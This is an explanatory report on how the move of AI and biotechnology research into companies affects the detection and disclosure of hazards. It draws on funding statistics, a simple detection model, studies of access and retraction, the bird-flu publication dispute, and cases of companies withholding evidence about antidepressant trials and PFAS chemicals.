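# Private, closed AI and biotechnology research and the detection of hazards

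## What has moved from public laboratories to companies

Companies fund and carry out most research and development (R&D) in the United States, and they build nearly all of the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) models. A generation ago, governments and universities had a larger part in both. The change matters for safety because research turns up dangers as well as products, such as a drug that damages the heart, a virus that spreads more easily than expected, or an AI model that can break into computer systems. Who learns of a danger, and how soon, depends partly on where the research took place and who may look at it. Outsiders who can read and repeat the research may catch a hazard that the original researchers missed or preferred to leave alone. They may also misuse what they read, so keeping research closed can prevent some harm.

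### Terms

Government-funded research is research that a public body pays for, whoever carries it out. It includes the work of a university virologist with a federal grant and that of an aircraft company engineer working on a defence contract. It may be secret or published.

In open research, outsiders can read, test and reuse the methods, results and, where possible, materials. In closed research, the methods, results or systems stay inside the company, university or ministry that did the work. Much research falls between the two. For example, a company may publish a paper about an AI model without releasing the model.

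Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Knowledge of how a virus enters human cells helps vaccine designers and could help a weapon-maker. An AI model that finds software flaws helps people who repair them as well as those who exploit them.

For a hazard in research to be removed, someone has to notice it (detection), people outside the organisation usually have to learn of it (disclosure), and someone has to act on it (correction). These steps do not always happen together. A company toxicologist who sees tumours in test animals has detected a hazard. If the company keeps the report private, it has not disclosed the hazard, but it may still correct the problem by changing the formula. Regulators and the public can also know about a danger and leave it in place for years. Any claim that private research is more or less dangerous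 than public research therefore needs to specify which step it concerns.

### Who pays, who does the work, and who can see it

Discussions of science "going private" often conflate who pays for research, where it is done, and how much access outsiders have to it. These can change separately, and in the United States they have. Businesses carried out about 57% of federally funded R&D in 1964, but only about 19% in 2024. Both percentages can be calculated from the spending series in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a brief from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the government's statistical office for research. Companies have long done research, but the source of the money they spend on it has changed.

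According to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), businesses funded 75% of all American R&D in 2024 ($743 billion) and performed 77% of it ($769 billion). The federal government funded 19% and performed 8%. Of businesses' R&D funding, 99% stayed within the business sector, so very little went to universities, where researchers usually build careers by publishing.

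The federal share of R&D funding has fallen by roughly a quarter since 2000, when it was about 25%, because company spending grew faster than federal spending. Federal spending still rose by about 60% after inflation between 2000 and 2024, from $92 billion to $148 billion in 2017 dollars.

These totals also exaggerate the change in one respect. Two-thirds of American R&D is experimental development, the work of turning knowledge into products and processes, and companies have always had good reasons to pay for that themselves. Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular application in view, makes a fairer comparison:

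| Share of US basic research funding | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 58% | 40% |
| Business | 19% | 34% |

The shift to companies is larger in basic research than in R&D as a whole, but it is incomplete. The federal government remains the largest funder of basic research, and universities and colleges still perform the largest share of it, 48%. Businesses performed 32% of basic research in 2024 and 91% of experimental development. NCSES (2026) gives a corrected figure of 65% for their share of applied research.

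The 2024 numbers are estimates, and NCSES warns that its figures for 2023 and 2024 are not fully comparable with earlier ones, because some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. This change lowered the recent totals, so if a comparison with 2000 is misleading, it probably understates the growth of business research.

The source of a project's funding is a poor guide to how open the research is. The wartime programme that built the atomic bomb was government-funded and extremely secret. Milder secrecy persists in ordinary statistics. A footnote in NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, a survey of research centres that depend on federal money, explains that some funders are unnamed "for security reasons or because the original source was not known". How much research this covers is unknown. Even when research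 is not secret, public funding does not settle whether the public can read the results for free. Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, notes that Congress asked for a briefing on whether the White House science office was repealing a Biden-era policy that requires immediate open access to federally funded research.

Companies sometimes publish a great deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its main models, which are the learned numbers that make a model work. Outsiders can run, examine and retrain these models without asking permission. University biologists have no comparable way to examine a classified defence project.

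Who funds research still matters for safety, because some American rules on dangerous biology apply only to institutions that take federal money. But outsiders' ability to detect a hazard depends far more directly on how much of the research they can see.

### Artificial intelligence

In AI the move to companies is nearly complete, at least for the systems that attract attention. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson traced industry's growing influence on the field in *Science* in 2023, and that influence has grown since. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6%), industry and universities together produced five, and universities on their own produced one. Between 2014 and 2025 Google produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, produced 26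 each.

The count comes from a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Epoch AI includes a model if it advances the state of the art, has historical significance or is highly cited, among other criteria. A modest university model built to test an idea about safety could easily fail to qualify. So the 91.6% measures who builds prominent models rather than who does AI research.

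The pattern is quite different for published papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding was 0.6% in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers, companies funded a tenth, and the rest named no funder.

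Acknowledgements give only a lower bound on companies' role in AI research, since an employee of a technology company need not thank the employer as a funder. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that studies of authors' affiliations find a larger industry presence, and they caution that the dip after 2020 may reflect companies publishing through their own channels instead of at conferences. The data also end in 2022, before most of the models that now dominate the field existed. The comparison does show that public money still supported a large part of what AI researchers published, while companies built the systems that people use.

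Cost explains much of this shift. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) attributes it to the data, computing power and engineering talent that leading models now require, which private firms have in quantity. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, according to the National Science Board. The 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university research across nearly all the sciences, is $8.8 billion. These figures give a sense of how far companies can outspend a university department, though they do not compare total private and public spending on AI, because NSF is not the only public funder.

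Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities find it harder to question, reproduce or contest the systems on which research increasingly depends. Their worry is about access, which company ownership does not necessarily restrict. Of the 95 models from 2025 in the Stanford HAI list, 45 were released through an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model on the company's computers, the most common form of release. The second most common was unrestricted open weights, which DeepSeek uses. Openness about how models are made is much rarer. Of the 95 models, 80 were released without their training code, so outsiders could not repeat the process that produced them even if they could afford to.

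### Biology

Companies also spend heavily on biology. American businesses spent $136 billion on biotechnology R&D in 2023, according to the National Science Board, and the pharmaceutical industry accounted for 78% of that. That total is nearly three times the fiscal 2026 budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, which the Association of American Universities (AAU) puts at $47.2 billion.

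The ratio somewhat overstates companies' role in exploring new biology. Only 6% of all business R&D spending in 2023 went to basic research. Federal agencies committed about $46 billion to life sciences R&D in fiscal 2024, 39% of it for basic research and most of the rest for applied research. Universities spend more on the life sciences than on all other fields combined, and the federal government pays for 55% of university research across all fields.

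Public money also still pays for much research on pathogens, the viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease. A laboratory that studies how a virus jumps between species has less to sell than one that develops a cancer drug, so it has less reason to look for investors. Pathogen research has therefore moved to companies less completely than AI research has. Building a leading AI model nearly always requires an expensive computing cluster, whereas a university group with a federal grant can still do important pathogen research.

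Companies have nonetheless entered fundamental biology with great success. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind for predicting the structure of proteins, and to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new ones. In their article, Chesterman and Loy describe the prize as an award for research conceived, executed and funded inside a corporate laboratory. That description fits Hassabis and Jumper, but Baker works at a public university, and his share of the prize suggests that companies and universities both contribute to the field.

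### The federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

The growth of company research explains most of the change since 2000. In early 2025 the Trump administration added a new cause by pushing scientific staff out of US federal agencies. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) also proposed cutting NIH by 40% and NSF by 57%. These proposed cuts did not take effect, though many accounts of American science still quote them as if they had.

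Congress refused most of the proposed cuts. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association that lobbies for the social sciences, records a small increase for NIH. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* gives the reduced sum for NSF. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) gives the totals for space, energy and environmental agencies, and MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* gives the size of several changes. In January 2026, President Trump signed the package that covers most of these agencies.

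| Agency | Fiscal 2026 budget | Change from fiscal 2025 | Source for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $47.2 billion | up 0.9% | COSSA |
| NSF | $8.8 billion | down from $9.1 billion | FedScoop |
| NASA | $24.4 billion | down nearly 2% | MeriTalk |
| Department of Energy, Office of Science | $8.4 billion | up about 2% | MeriTalk |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | $6.2 billion | roughly flat | Zhang |
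| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $8.8 billion | down | MeriTalk |

In mid-November 2026, Congress had not yet decided the fiscal 2027 budgets, which were due by 11 December. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that Senate appropriators, unlike their House colleagues, want modest increases for NSF and for NASA's science.

Budgets are an imperfect guide to what laboratories can do. Riddle (2026), in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*, found NASA staff working among empty desks after many colleagues had accepted an offer to resign, and warned that restoring money does not necessarily bring back the programmes that lost it. Restored funding also does not replace the expertise of a scientist who left after twenty years of working on a particular toxin. The January package, as released by its negotiators, barred agencies from cutting more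 than 5% of a programme's staff or funding without congressional approval, but the departures of 2025 had already happened.

In fiscal 2025, R&D inside civilian federal facilities decreased by 14%, while R&D inside defence facilities increased by 16% (NCSES, 2026). The Department of Defense now accounts for 77% of the research that the government does in laboratories it both owns and operates. The government's own research therefore grew in total, and it moved towards the department with the strongest reasons for secrecy. Federal commitments to basic research also fell by 4.5%, according to preliminary figures in NCSES's *Summary of federal obligations and outlays*. Commitments to the basic research that agencies carry out themselves fell by 22%, but this only returned them to about their 2023 level after a 27% rise the year before.

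Some public bodies matter more for detecting hazards than their size suggests. The EPA's Office of Research and Development studied what pollutants and chemicals do to people and ecosystems. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was eliminating the office and moving some of the work to a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigates dangers at work, from dust to solvents. Both kinds of work uncover harms that a company may have little commercial reason to look for in its own products or factories. Agency budget totals don't show how much of this work is done. Most of the EPA's money goes to purposes other than research, so the agency could close its main scientific office with little change in its overall budget. The 14% fall in civilian laboratories is a better warning sign than any appropriation,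 although it covers astronomy and cancer research as well as hazard detection.

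## How open research finds and corrects hazards, and what openness costs

A field's move into companies makes people less safe only if outsiders with access to the research catch dangers that insiders miss or keep quiet about. Economists have measured parts of that process, though mostly in studies of errors and scientific progress rather than of danger. Openness also carries a risk, because a few results may help attackers more than defenders.

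### From publication to correction

In a hypothetical example, a university laboratory publishes a paper reporting that a new solvent did no harm to rats. The paper is wrong because the rats breathed the solvent too briefly for liver damage to appear.

Readers of the paper have the first chance to catch the mistake. A toxicologist could spot the short exposure in an afternoon at her desk if the paper states how long it lasted. She couldn't do so from a press release announcing that the solvent had passed its safety tests.

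Replication, which means repeating an experiment to see whether the result holds, takes much more. The toxicologist needs the solvent itself, and the manufacturer may refuse to sell it or attach conditions to its use. She also needs animals, a laboratory, months of staff time and the funding for all of it. Scientists mostly build careers on new findings, so few want to spend a grant repeating someone else's experiment.

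Much checking therefore happens as a by-product of other work. Another team might assume the solvent is harmless, use it in a study of liver enzymes, and get readings that make no sense. That team did not set out to test the original paper, but it now has a reason to. Follow-on research like this depends as much as replication does on access to materials and permission to use them. The people who do it also bring different instruments and expectations, which helps them notice things the first laboratory overlooked.

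Scientists control only part of the last step, correction. The journal can retract the paper, publicly declaring that readers should not rely on it. But a regulator would have to restrict the solvent, or a manufacturer change it. Open research gives regulators and manufacturers evidence, though it cannot make them act on it.

The same steps apply to an AI model, but the obstacles are different. Outsiders can often test how a model behaves, but they can rarely repeat the training that produced it. They may therefore discover that a model gives dangerous advice but be unable to find out why.

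Paying for checks may become a bigger problem as AI takes on more research. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is pushing the cost of a new hypothesis towards zero while the cost of physically testing one stays high. In drug development, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. If the paper is right, more claims will compete for the same laboratories, and the average claim will get fewer physical checks unless someone pays for more checks.

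### A small model of detection

A company has few people examining its research, but they can see everything, while open research may have many more examiners who each see less. A simple formula helps to compare the two. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that *n* people examine a piece of research with a flaw in it. Each of them notices the flaw with probability *p*, and they work independently. One person misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one person notices is:

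1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table assumes that outsiders always publish what they find.

| Who checks | Chance that someone notices | Chance that the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 outsiders, *p* = 0.05 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 insiders, *p* = 0.3, who disclose everything | 66% | 66% |
| 3 insiders, *p* = 0.3, who disclose half of what they find | 66% | 33% |
| Both groups, with insiders disclosing half | 88% | 76% |

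The three insiders are slightly more likely to detect the flaw than the twenty outsiders. Giving the insiders a much higher *p* is reasonable because they have the raw data and can question the person who ran the experiment. Closed research falls behind in this example only because the insiders keep half of their findings private. Eight outsiders would give the public the same one-in-three chance of hearing about the flaw as the three insiders do.

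Even leaving aside the flaws that a company repairs quietly, the model is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that companies withhold flaws at random. A company has most reason to keep quiet about the flaws that would cost it most, and some manufacturers have kept quiet about evidence against their own products. The half of the flaws that becomes public could therefore be the less serious half.

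The outsiders' 64% chance of noticing the flaw also depends on how complete the published method is and how many people read it closely. If the paper leaves out important details of the method, and *p* drops from 0.05 to 0.01 as a result, twenty outsiders have only an 18% chance. If the method is complete but only five people read it closely, the chance is 23%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the checkers work independently. Scientists in one field learn from the same textbooks, use the same software and test on the same strains of animal, so if one of them misses a flaw, the rest may well miss it too. Suppose that nobody with the standard training can see half of all flaws, and that each outsider has a 10% chance of catching any of the others. The average outsider still catches 5% of flaws, as before, but twenty outsiders together now catch 44% instead of 64%, and adding more cannot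 raise the figure above 50%.

Insiders have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because they share an employer and a deadline as well as training. With the same blind spot, the three insiders' chance falls from 66% to 47%. Either group can address this by bringing in people who think differently. For example, one statistician might see a mistake that a hundred more toxicologists would miss because they have learned to ignore it.

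### What happens when access changes

No study has compared how many hazards people catch in open and closed research. Economists have instead measured follow-on research and the correction of errors by other scientists after access to research changed. Their results are only indirect evidence about hazard detection, because they reflect the number and variety of people who could notice a hazard.

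The best-known case is the race to sequence the human genome, which meant working out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, later required its laboratories to post each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm, began sequencing in 1999, published a draft in 2001 and sold access to its data. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft, so Celera controlled any given gene for two years at most.

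Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, asked whether Celera's terms slowed later research. Of the 27,882 genes in her data, 1,682 were subject to those terms for some time. The terms were mild by the standards of closed research. Anyone could view the data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial work and publish their results. They could not redistribute it, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access.

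Even these limits seem to have discouraged work on Celera's genes. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications on its links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for genes that the public project sequenced in the same year as Celera's. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

That comparison could mislead, because the public project first targeted genes it expected to matter in medicine, which may have left Celera with less important ones. Williams ran two more tests. One followed the same genes over time and found that publications increased once a gene entered the public domain. The other compared Celera genes only with one another. The public project reached 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it was reached. Scientists soon published at similar rates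 on both groups, but knowledge about the later group lagged for years, by an amount consistent with permanently losing one year's research. Across all the tests, Williams estimates that later research and products fell by roughly 20% to 30%.

Williams does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project originally planned to finish in 2005. After Celera appeared, the project moved its target to 2003 and also released an early draft. Many observers credit the competition for this. If they are right, competition from a closed company made the open data available sooner, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from two years of licences.

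Genetically engineered mice are a second case, in which access changed more sharply. Biologists engineer mice to carry particular genes, including genes that cause tumours. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two important techniques, Cre-lox and Onco, and restricted what academics could do with the resulting mice. In the late 1990s NIH negotiated two agreements that gave academics free use of the mice and ended DuPont's claims on their later discoveries. DuPont kept its commercial rights, according to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*.

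*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) compared later research on these mice with research on mice that the agreements did not cover. Freer access brought in new researchers and led to more varied lines of work. It did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, though it might have if inventors had been relying on the restrictions for their reward.

An earlier version of the study, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), estimated the size of these effects by tracking citations to 2,171 papers, each of which had introduced one kind of mouse. Only 130 of the papers described Cre-lox or Onco mice. Once the agreements had time to take effect, annual citations to those papers rose by 30% relative to the rest. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited the mouse before rose by 38%. Citations by those who had cited it rose by 13%, which could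 be due to chance.

The newcomers matter more for safety than the total. Free access increased *n* in the formula by adding people who were less likely to share the habits of the mouse's first users. Whether they caught more mistakes is unknown, because a citation usually shows only that somebody used the mouse, not whether they learned anything worrying from it.

Celera's data and DuPont's mice were also far more accessible than an unpublished company experiment. Full secrecy would presumably discourage outside work even more, but neither study tested it. Free access does not guarantee attention, however. Celera never controlled the great majority of the genes in Williams's data, yet the median gene had no publications on its links to traits between 2001 and 2009. A flaw in publicly available research can go unnoticed for years if nobody follows up on the work.

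### How well retraction works

When checkers find a serious error, retraction is the most formal way to warn other scientists. *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) compared biomedical papers that journals retracted between 1972 and 2006 with similar papers that were not retracted. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing, the study covered 677 retractions and used the papers published just before and just after each retracted one for comparison.

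Journals retracted nearly 15% of these papers in the year of publication and half of them within 24 months. Annual citations then dropped by 65% relative to the comparison papers. The decline grew from 50% in the first year to 72% by the tenth. Most scientists seem to learn that a result has been retracted and stop building on it.

Attention was a key predictor of retraction. Retracted papers tended to attract many citations in their first year, and their authors were more likely to work at leading American universities. The more likely explanation is that more people read famous papers, though such papers may contain more errors. The formula predicts the same pattern, since 200 careful readers are much more likely than two to find a paper's errors.

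The speed of correction is less reassuring than it looks, because Furman and colleagues could time only the errors that somebody eventually caught. They acknowledge that they cannot measure how much false science remains in circulation. Their data also stop in 2006, so they would not include an error in a 2004 paper that was found in 2010. The slowest corrections are therefore the most likely to be missing.

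Some scientists also keep relying on retracted work. In the discussion below the Scholarly Kitchen article, Phil Davis, its author, quotes a study by John Budd and colleagues of 67 papers retracted in 2005. Other papers cited them 965 times after retraction. Budd's team examined 144 of the citing papers, and only eight acknowledged that anything was wrong. One cause is that researchers who have saved a copy of a paper have little reason to check whether the journal has withdrawn it. Publishers are also partly to blame. Davis writes that many are reluctant to retract papers without the authors' permission and that their notices are often ambiguous.

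Davis also cites a study by Anne Neale and colleagues that found no significant fall in citations after retraction. Furman replied that his team had compared each paper with its own earlier record, while Neale's had counted total citations after retraction. Retracted papers start with more citations than neighbouring papers, so they can lose a large share and still be cited as often. Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that retraction reduces a false paper's influence but does not end it.

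A retraction can also harm sound research in the same field. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 1,100 retractions and found that earlier papers on related subjects lost 5% to 10% of their citations. The loss was greater when the retracted paper involved fraud or misconduct than when it contained an honest mistake. Some of the loss reflects sensible caution about a shaky field, but some is probably unfair to careful authors who worked on the same question.

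### When the information is true

Retraction deals with false claims, such as the claim that a solvent is harmless, but research can also be dangerous because it is correct. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been peer-reviewed, takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

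Checking results openly can make an information hazard worse. When a second laboratory repeats a dangerous experiment and gets the same result, everyone, including a would-be attacker, learns that the method works. Publication is also nearly irreversible. Davis found many copies of published papers on laboratory websites, in library repositories and in researchers' personal collections, where a retraction does not reach them. Copies of a dangerous protocol would survive in the same places.

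Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends heavily on what defenders can do with the information. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, its maker can write a repair and send it to millions of computers within days. Vaccine developers also benefit from a report on how a virus might become more contagious, but they need far longer to respond, and people then have to take the vaccine. Attackers' abilities matter too. A method that requires a specialised laboratory and years of practice is useful to few people, and publishing it adds little danger if those people could easily have found it elsewhere. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) lists many questions about publication, which cover several of these considerations and what science loses in quality control when researchers withhold results.

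In AI research, a paper showing how users can trick a model into ignoring its safety training gives the developer a chance to fix the model, if it runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer has already released the weights, it can improve the next version but cannot repair the copies that people have downloaded. Publishing such a paper is therefore safer when the weights have not been released. The risk also depends on the paper's subject, since a method for testing whether a model is dangerous usually helps an attacker less than a method for making it more capable.

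A rough calculation shows why experts disagree so sharply about the worst cases. Suppose that publication raises the public's chance of learning about a flaw from 33% to 64%, that people always correct a flaw once they know of it, and that an uncorrected flaw has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident. Publication then prevents about three accidents for every hundred such flaws. If misuse would do as much harm as an accident, publishing is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of misuse by less than about three percentage points. If misuse would be a thousand times worse, as a deliberate pandemic might be, the limit falls to about 3 in 100,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, so two people can agree about everything in a paper and still disagree about whether a journal should print it.

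### The dispute over bird flu

Biologists debated this publicly in 2011 and 2012, after two teams, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, independently engineered forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. Supporters say such experiments help predict epidemics and design vaccines. Critics worry that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, and that the published results could help someone make one to cause harm.

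The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, at first wanted the journals to leave out key details, but it revised its position in March 2012. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) recount in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* that the board and the editors eventually favoured publication.

That same year, the journal *Nature* adopted a general policy against removing key findings from papers or sending them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, its editor, later told the National Academies why. Other scientists need the data and methods to review a result properly and build on it. A field becomes less reliable when nobody can reproduce its results, and young scientists may avoid a subject if they cannot be sure of publishing in it. Campbell also thought that limiting the full version to selected readers would fail in practice, because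 someone would have to hold it and decide who deserved to see it, and a university that received it could hardly keep it confidential.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and David Relman of Stanford University argued that some biology falls between research that everybody should see and research that governments should classify. At a National Academies workshop, Imperiale suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information rather than banning it permanently. Others at the workshop answered that identifying the danger and dealing with it through regulation or technology would be better than keeping it secret and doing nothing. They added that other countries now fund and publish such research too, so American restraint may achieve less than it once did.

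Campbell's practical objection to restricted lists seems strong for a paper that thousands of scientists want to read, but it is weaker for a single detail that only a few specialists need. In 2014 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* left key gene sequences out of two papers on a new form of botulinum toxin, after consulting the authors and several government agencies.

Such cases are rare. Musunuri and colleagues also describe disputes over a reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, but both studies were published. *Nature* sought a technical assessment of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk. Perhaps none of the six was dangerous enough to hold back, or perhaps journals are bad at recognising danger. Imperiale told the National Academies that neither editors nor reviewers have the right training to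 recognise it and that funders should identify risky projects at the start.

When a manuscript reaches a journal, the researchers have already made the virus it describes. An editor can limit who learns how they made it but can do nothing about the risk of an escape. A funder can consider both the spread of the method and the risk of an escape before the work begins. After the H5N1 dispute, the US health department introduced a review of certain bird flu proposals before funding them. That approach works only for projects that need the funder's money.

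Editors have also lost some control over when results come out, because many biologists now post preprints, manuscripts that anyone can read before outside experts have reviewed them. Musunuri and colleagues see this as the loss of a late safeguard, though they concede that nobody knows how well peer review catches dual-use risks. They also recognise the benefits of speed. Chinese researchers quickly shared the genome of the COVID-19 virus, and fast exchange of results was central to the scientific response to the pandemic.

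### Searching an open archive for dangerous papers

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, to gauge how much worrying material preprint servers hold. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from official lists, such as the names of dangerous pathogens, and found matches in 2,361 (4.5%).

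They then used GPT-4.1, an AI model, to score the 1,000 most recent of these preprints three times each, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. The criteria covered research that US policy treats as a dual-use concern, pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and warning signs that the researchers devised themselves. The team flagged any preprint that averaged 3 or higher on at least one criterion, which came to 232 of the 1,000.

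This 23% applies only to papers that the keyword search had already picked out, not to biology preprints in general. If the same rate held for all 2,361 matches, about 550 preprints would qualify, or roughly 1% of the archive. This estimate assumes that the newest matches resemble the older ones and that the keyword search missed nothing.

The scores are unreliable. A second AI model gave the screened papers an average score of 0.19 across all criteria, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. On nine of the 17 criteria, GPT-4.1's three rounds of scoring were too inconsistent to support even exploratory conclusions by the standard that the researchers cite. The pipeline did separate relevant from irrelevant work, since 500 random preprints that the keyword search had not selected scored close to zero. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that no large group of human experts checked the flagged papers,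 and they do not claim that any of the papers would enable an attack. Many could be ordinary public health research with alarming vocabulary.

Even so, the study is good evidence that open archives contain at least some material that biosecurity officials would want to look at. Because the archives are open, four researchers with no special access could examine two years of biology preprints and publish their method for others to criticize. Nobody outside a company can do that with the company's unpublished experiments. However, someone looking for dangerous papers could use the same cheap AI tools to run the same search.

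### Releasing part of a result

Many recent proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Sharma and colleagues suggest publishing summaries openly and controlling access to the riskiest methods. Atanda and colleagues designed a review procedure for RAND's own biosecurity research. Reviewers rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the combined rating places a project in one of four categories. Researchers can publish low-risk work as usual. For riskier work, they may have to leave out sensitive methods or data, and in rare cases they have to stop the work.

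Under the procedure, reviewers should repeat the assessment during a project, which makes sense because results can surprise the people who planned the experiment. The procedure also calls for an independent review body, but the organisation that wants to publish a result or keep it private runs most of the process, and Atanda and colleagues admit that such self-regulation can fall short. A company could use the procedure to protect the public from a dangerous method or itself from embarrassment, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

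Holding back the method also makes errors harder to find, as Campbell complained. But the detection formula suggests that a small group with full access could make up for the loss. Ten independent experts who each had the insiders' 30% chance of spotting a flaw would catch 97% of flaws, far more than twenty outsiders with only the published paper. This is the reasoning behind controlled access for outside researchers, which some people also want for AI models. The result holds only if the ten experts have different blind spots and are free to report what they find. A company could undermine these conditions by picking former employees, who may share its insiders' blind spots, or by having the experts sign an agreement not to criticise it.

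## What companies did with evidence of harm from their own products

In the previous section's detection model, insiders were assumed to disclose half of the flaws they find. Lawsuits, regulators' files and former employees have exposed a few real cases in enough detail to compare what a company knew with what it told other people. Four of the best documented concern antidepressants, industrial chemicals, oil and social media. In all four, people working for the company found evidence of harm, often through good science, but what the companies did with that evidence varied considerably.

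### Drug trials that the regulator saw and doctors did not

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will measure success, then submit the results and raw data afterwards. Medical journals, where doctors look for evidence, don't have the same power to require this information.

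In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared FDA reviews with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they used FDA reviews that other colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look successful, and only 3 were published as unsuccessful. A doctor who read every published paper would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% positive. All 11 misleading papers highlighted a different measure from the one the researchers had told the FDA they would use, and 9 of them left out the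 original measure.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by how much patients vary. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals overstated the benefit by 32%. The drugs still worked better than a placebo, but their side effects were no smaller than before, so some patients probably accepted those side effects for less benefit than they expected.

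The study could not establish whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. Journals do prefer positive results, but that explains the unpublished trials better than it explains the 11 papers with a new main result.

The companies disclosed their failures to the FDA, the only body that could keep the drugs off the market, and it had the full data when it approved them. Prescribers and patients did not learn of the failures until several researchers used a freedom of information law to obtain the data.

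### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

PFAS are thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and persist in the environment and in human bodies. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans, food packaging and firefighting foam. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M, the main American producers, with the published research.

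In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses, and recommended handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's own laboratory had found that C8, a PFAS now usually called PFOA, was highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 the laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a closely related salt, and both died two days later.

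The companies then surveyed their workers about pregnancies. At DuPont, two of eight pregnancies had produced babies with eye or facial defects. Eight pregnancies are far too few to establish a cause, but in a 1981 study, 3M attributed eye changes in rat fetuses to C8. DuPont moved women away from the chemical as what it called a precaution. It told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company.

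In 1978 DuPont's physician noticed that an unusually large share of workers near Teflon had raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage. Two laboratories rechecked the samples using different definitions of "normal". DuPont adopted the more permissive definition and reported no conclusive evidence of a problem. A later review, *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, calls it remarkable how little either company studied the risks in depth after the early warnings. Detection was therefore also partly at fault, because the companies found several dangers early and then did not look much harder.

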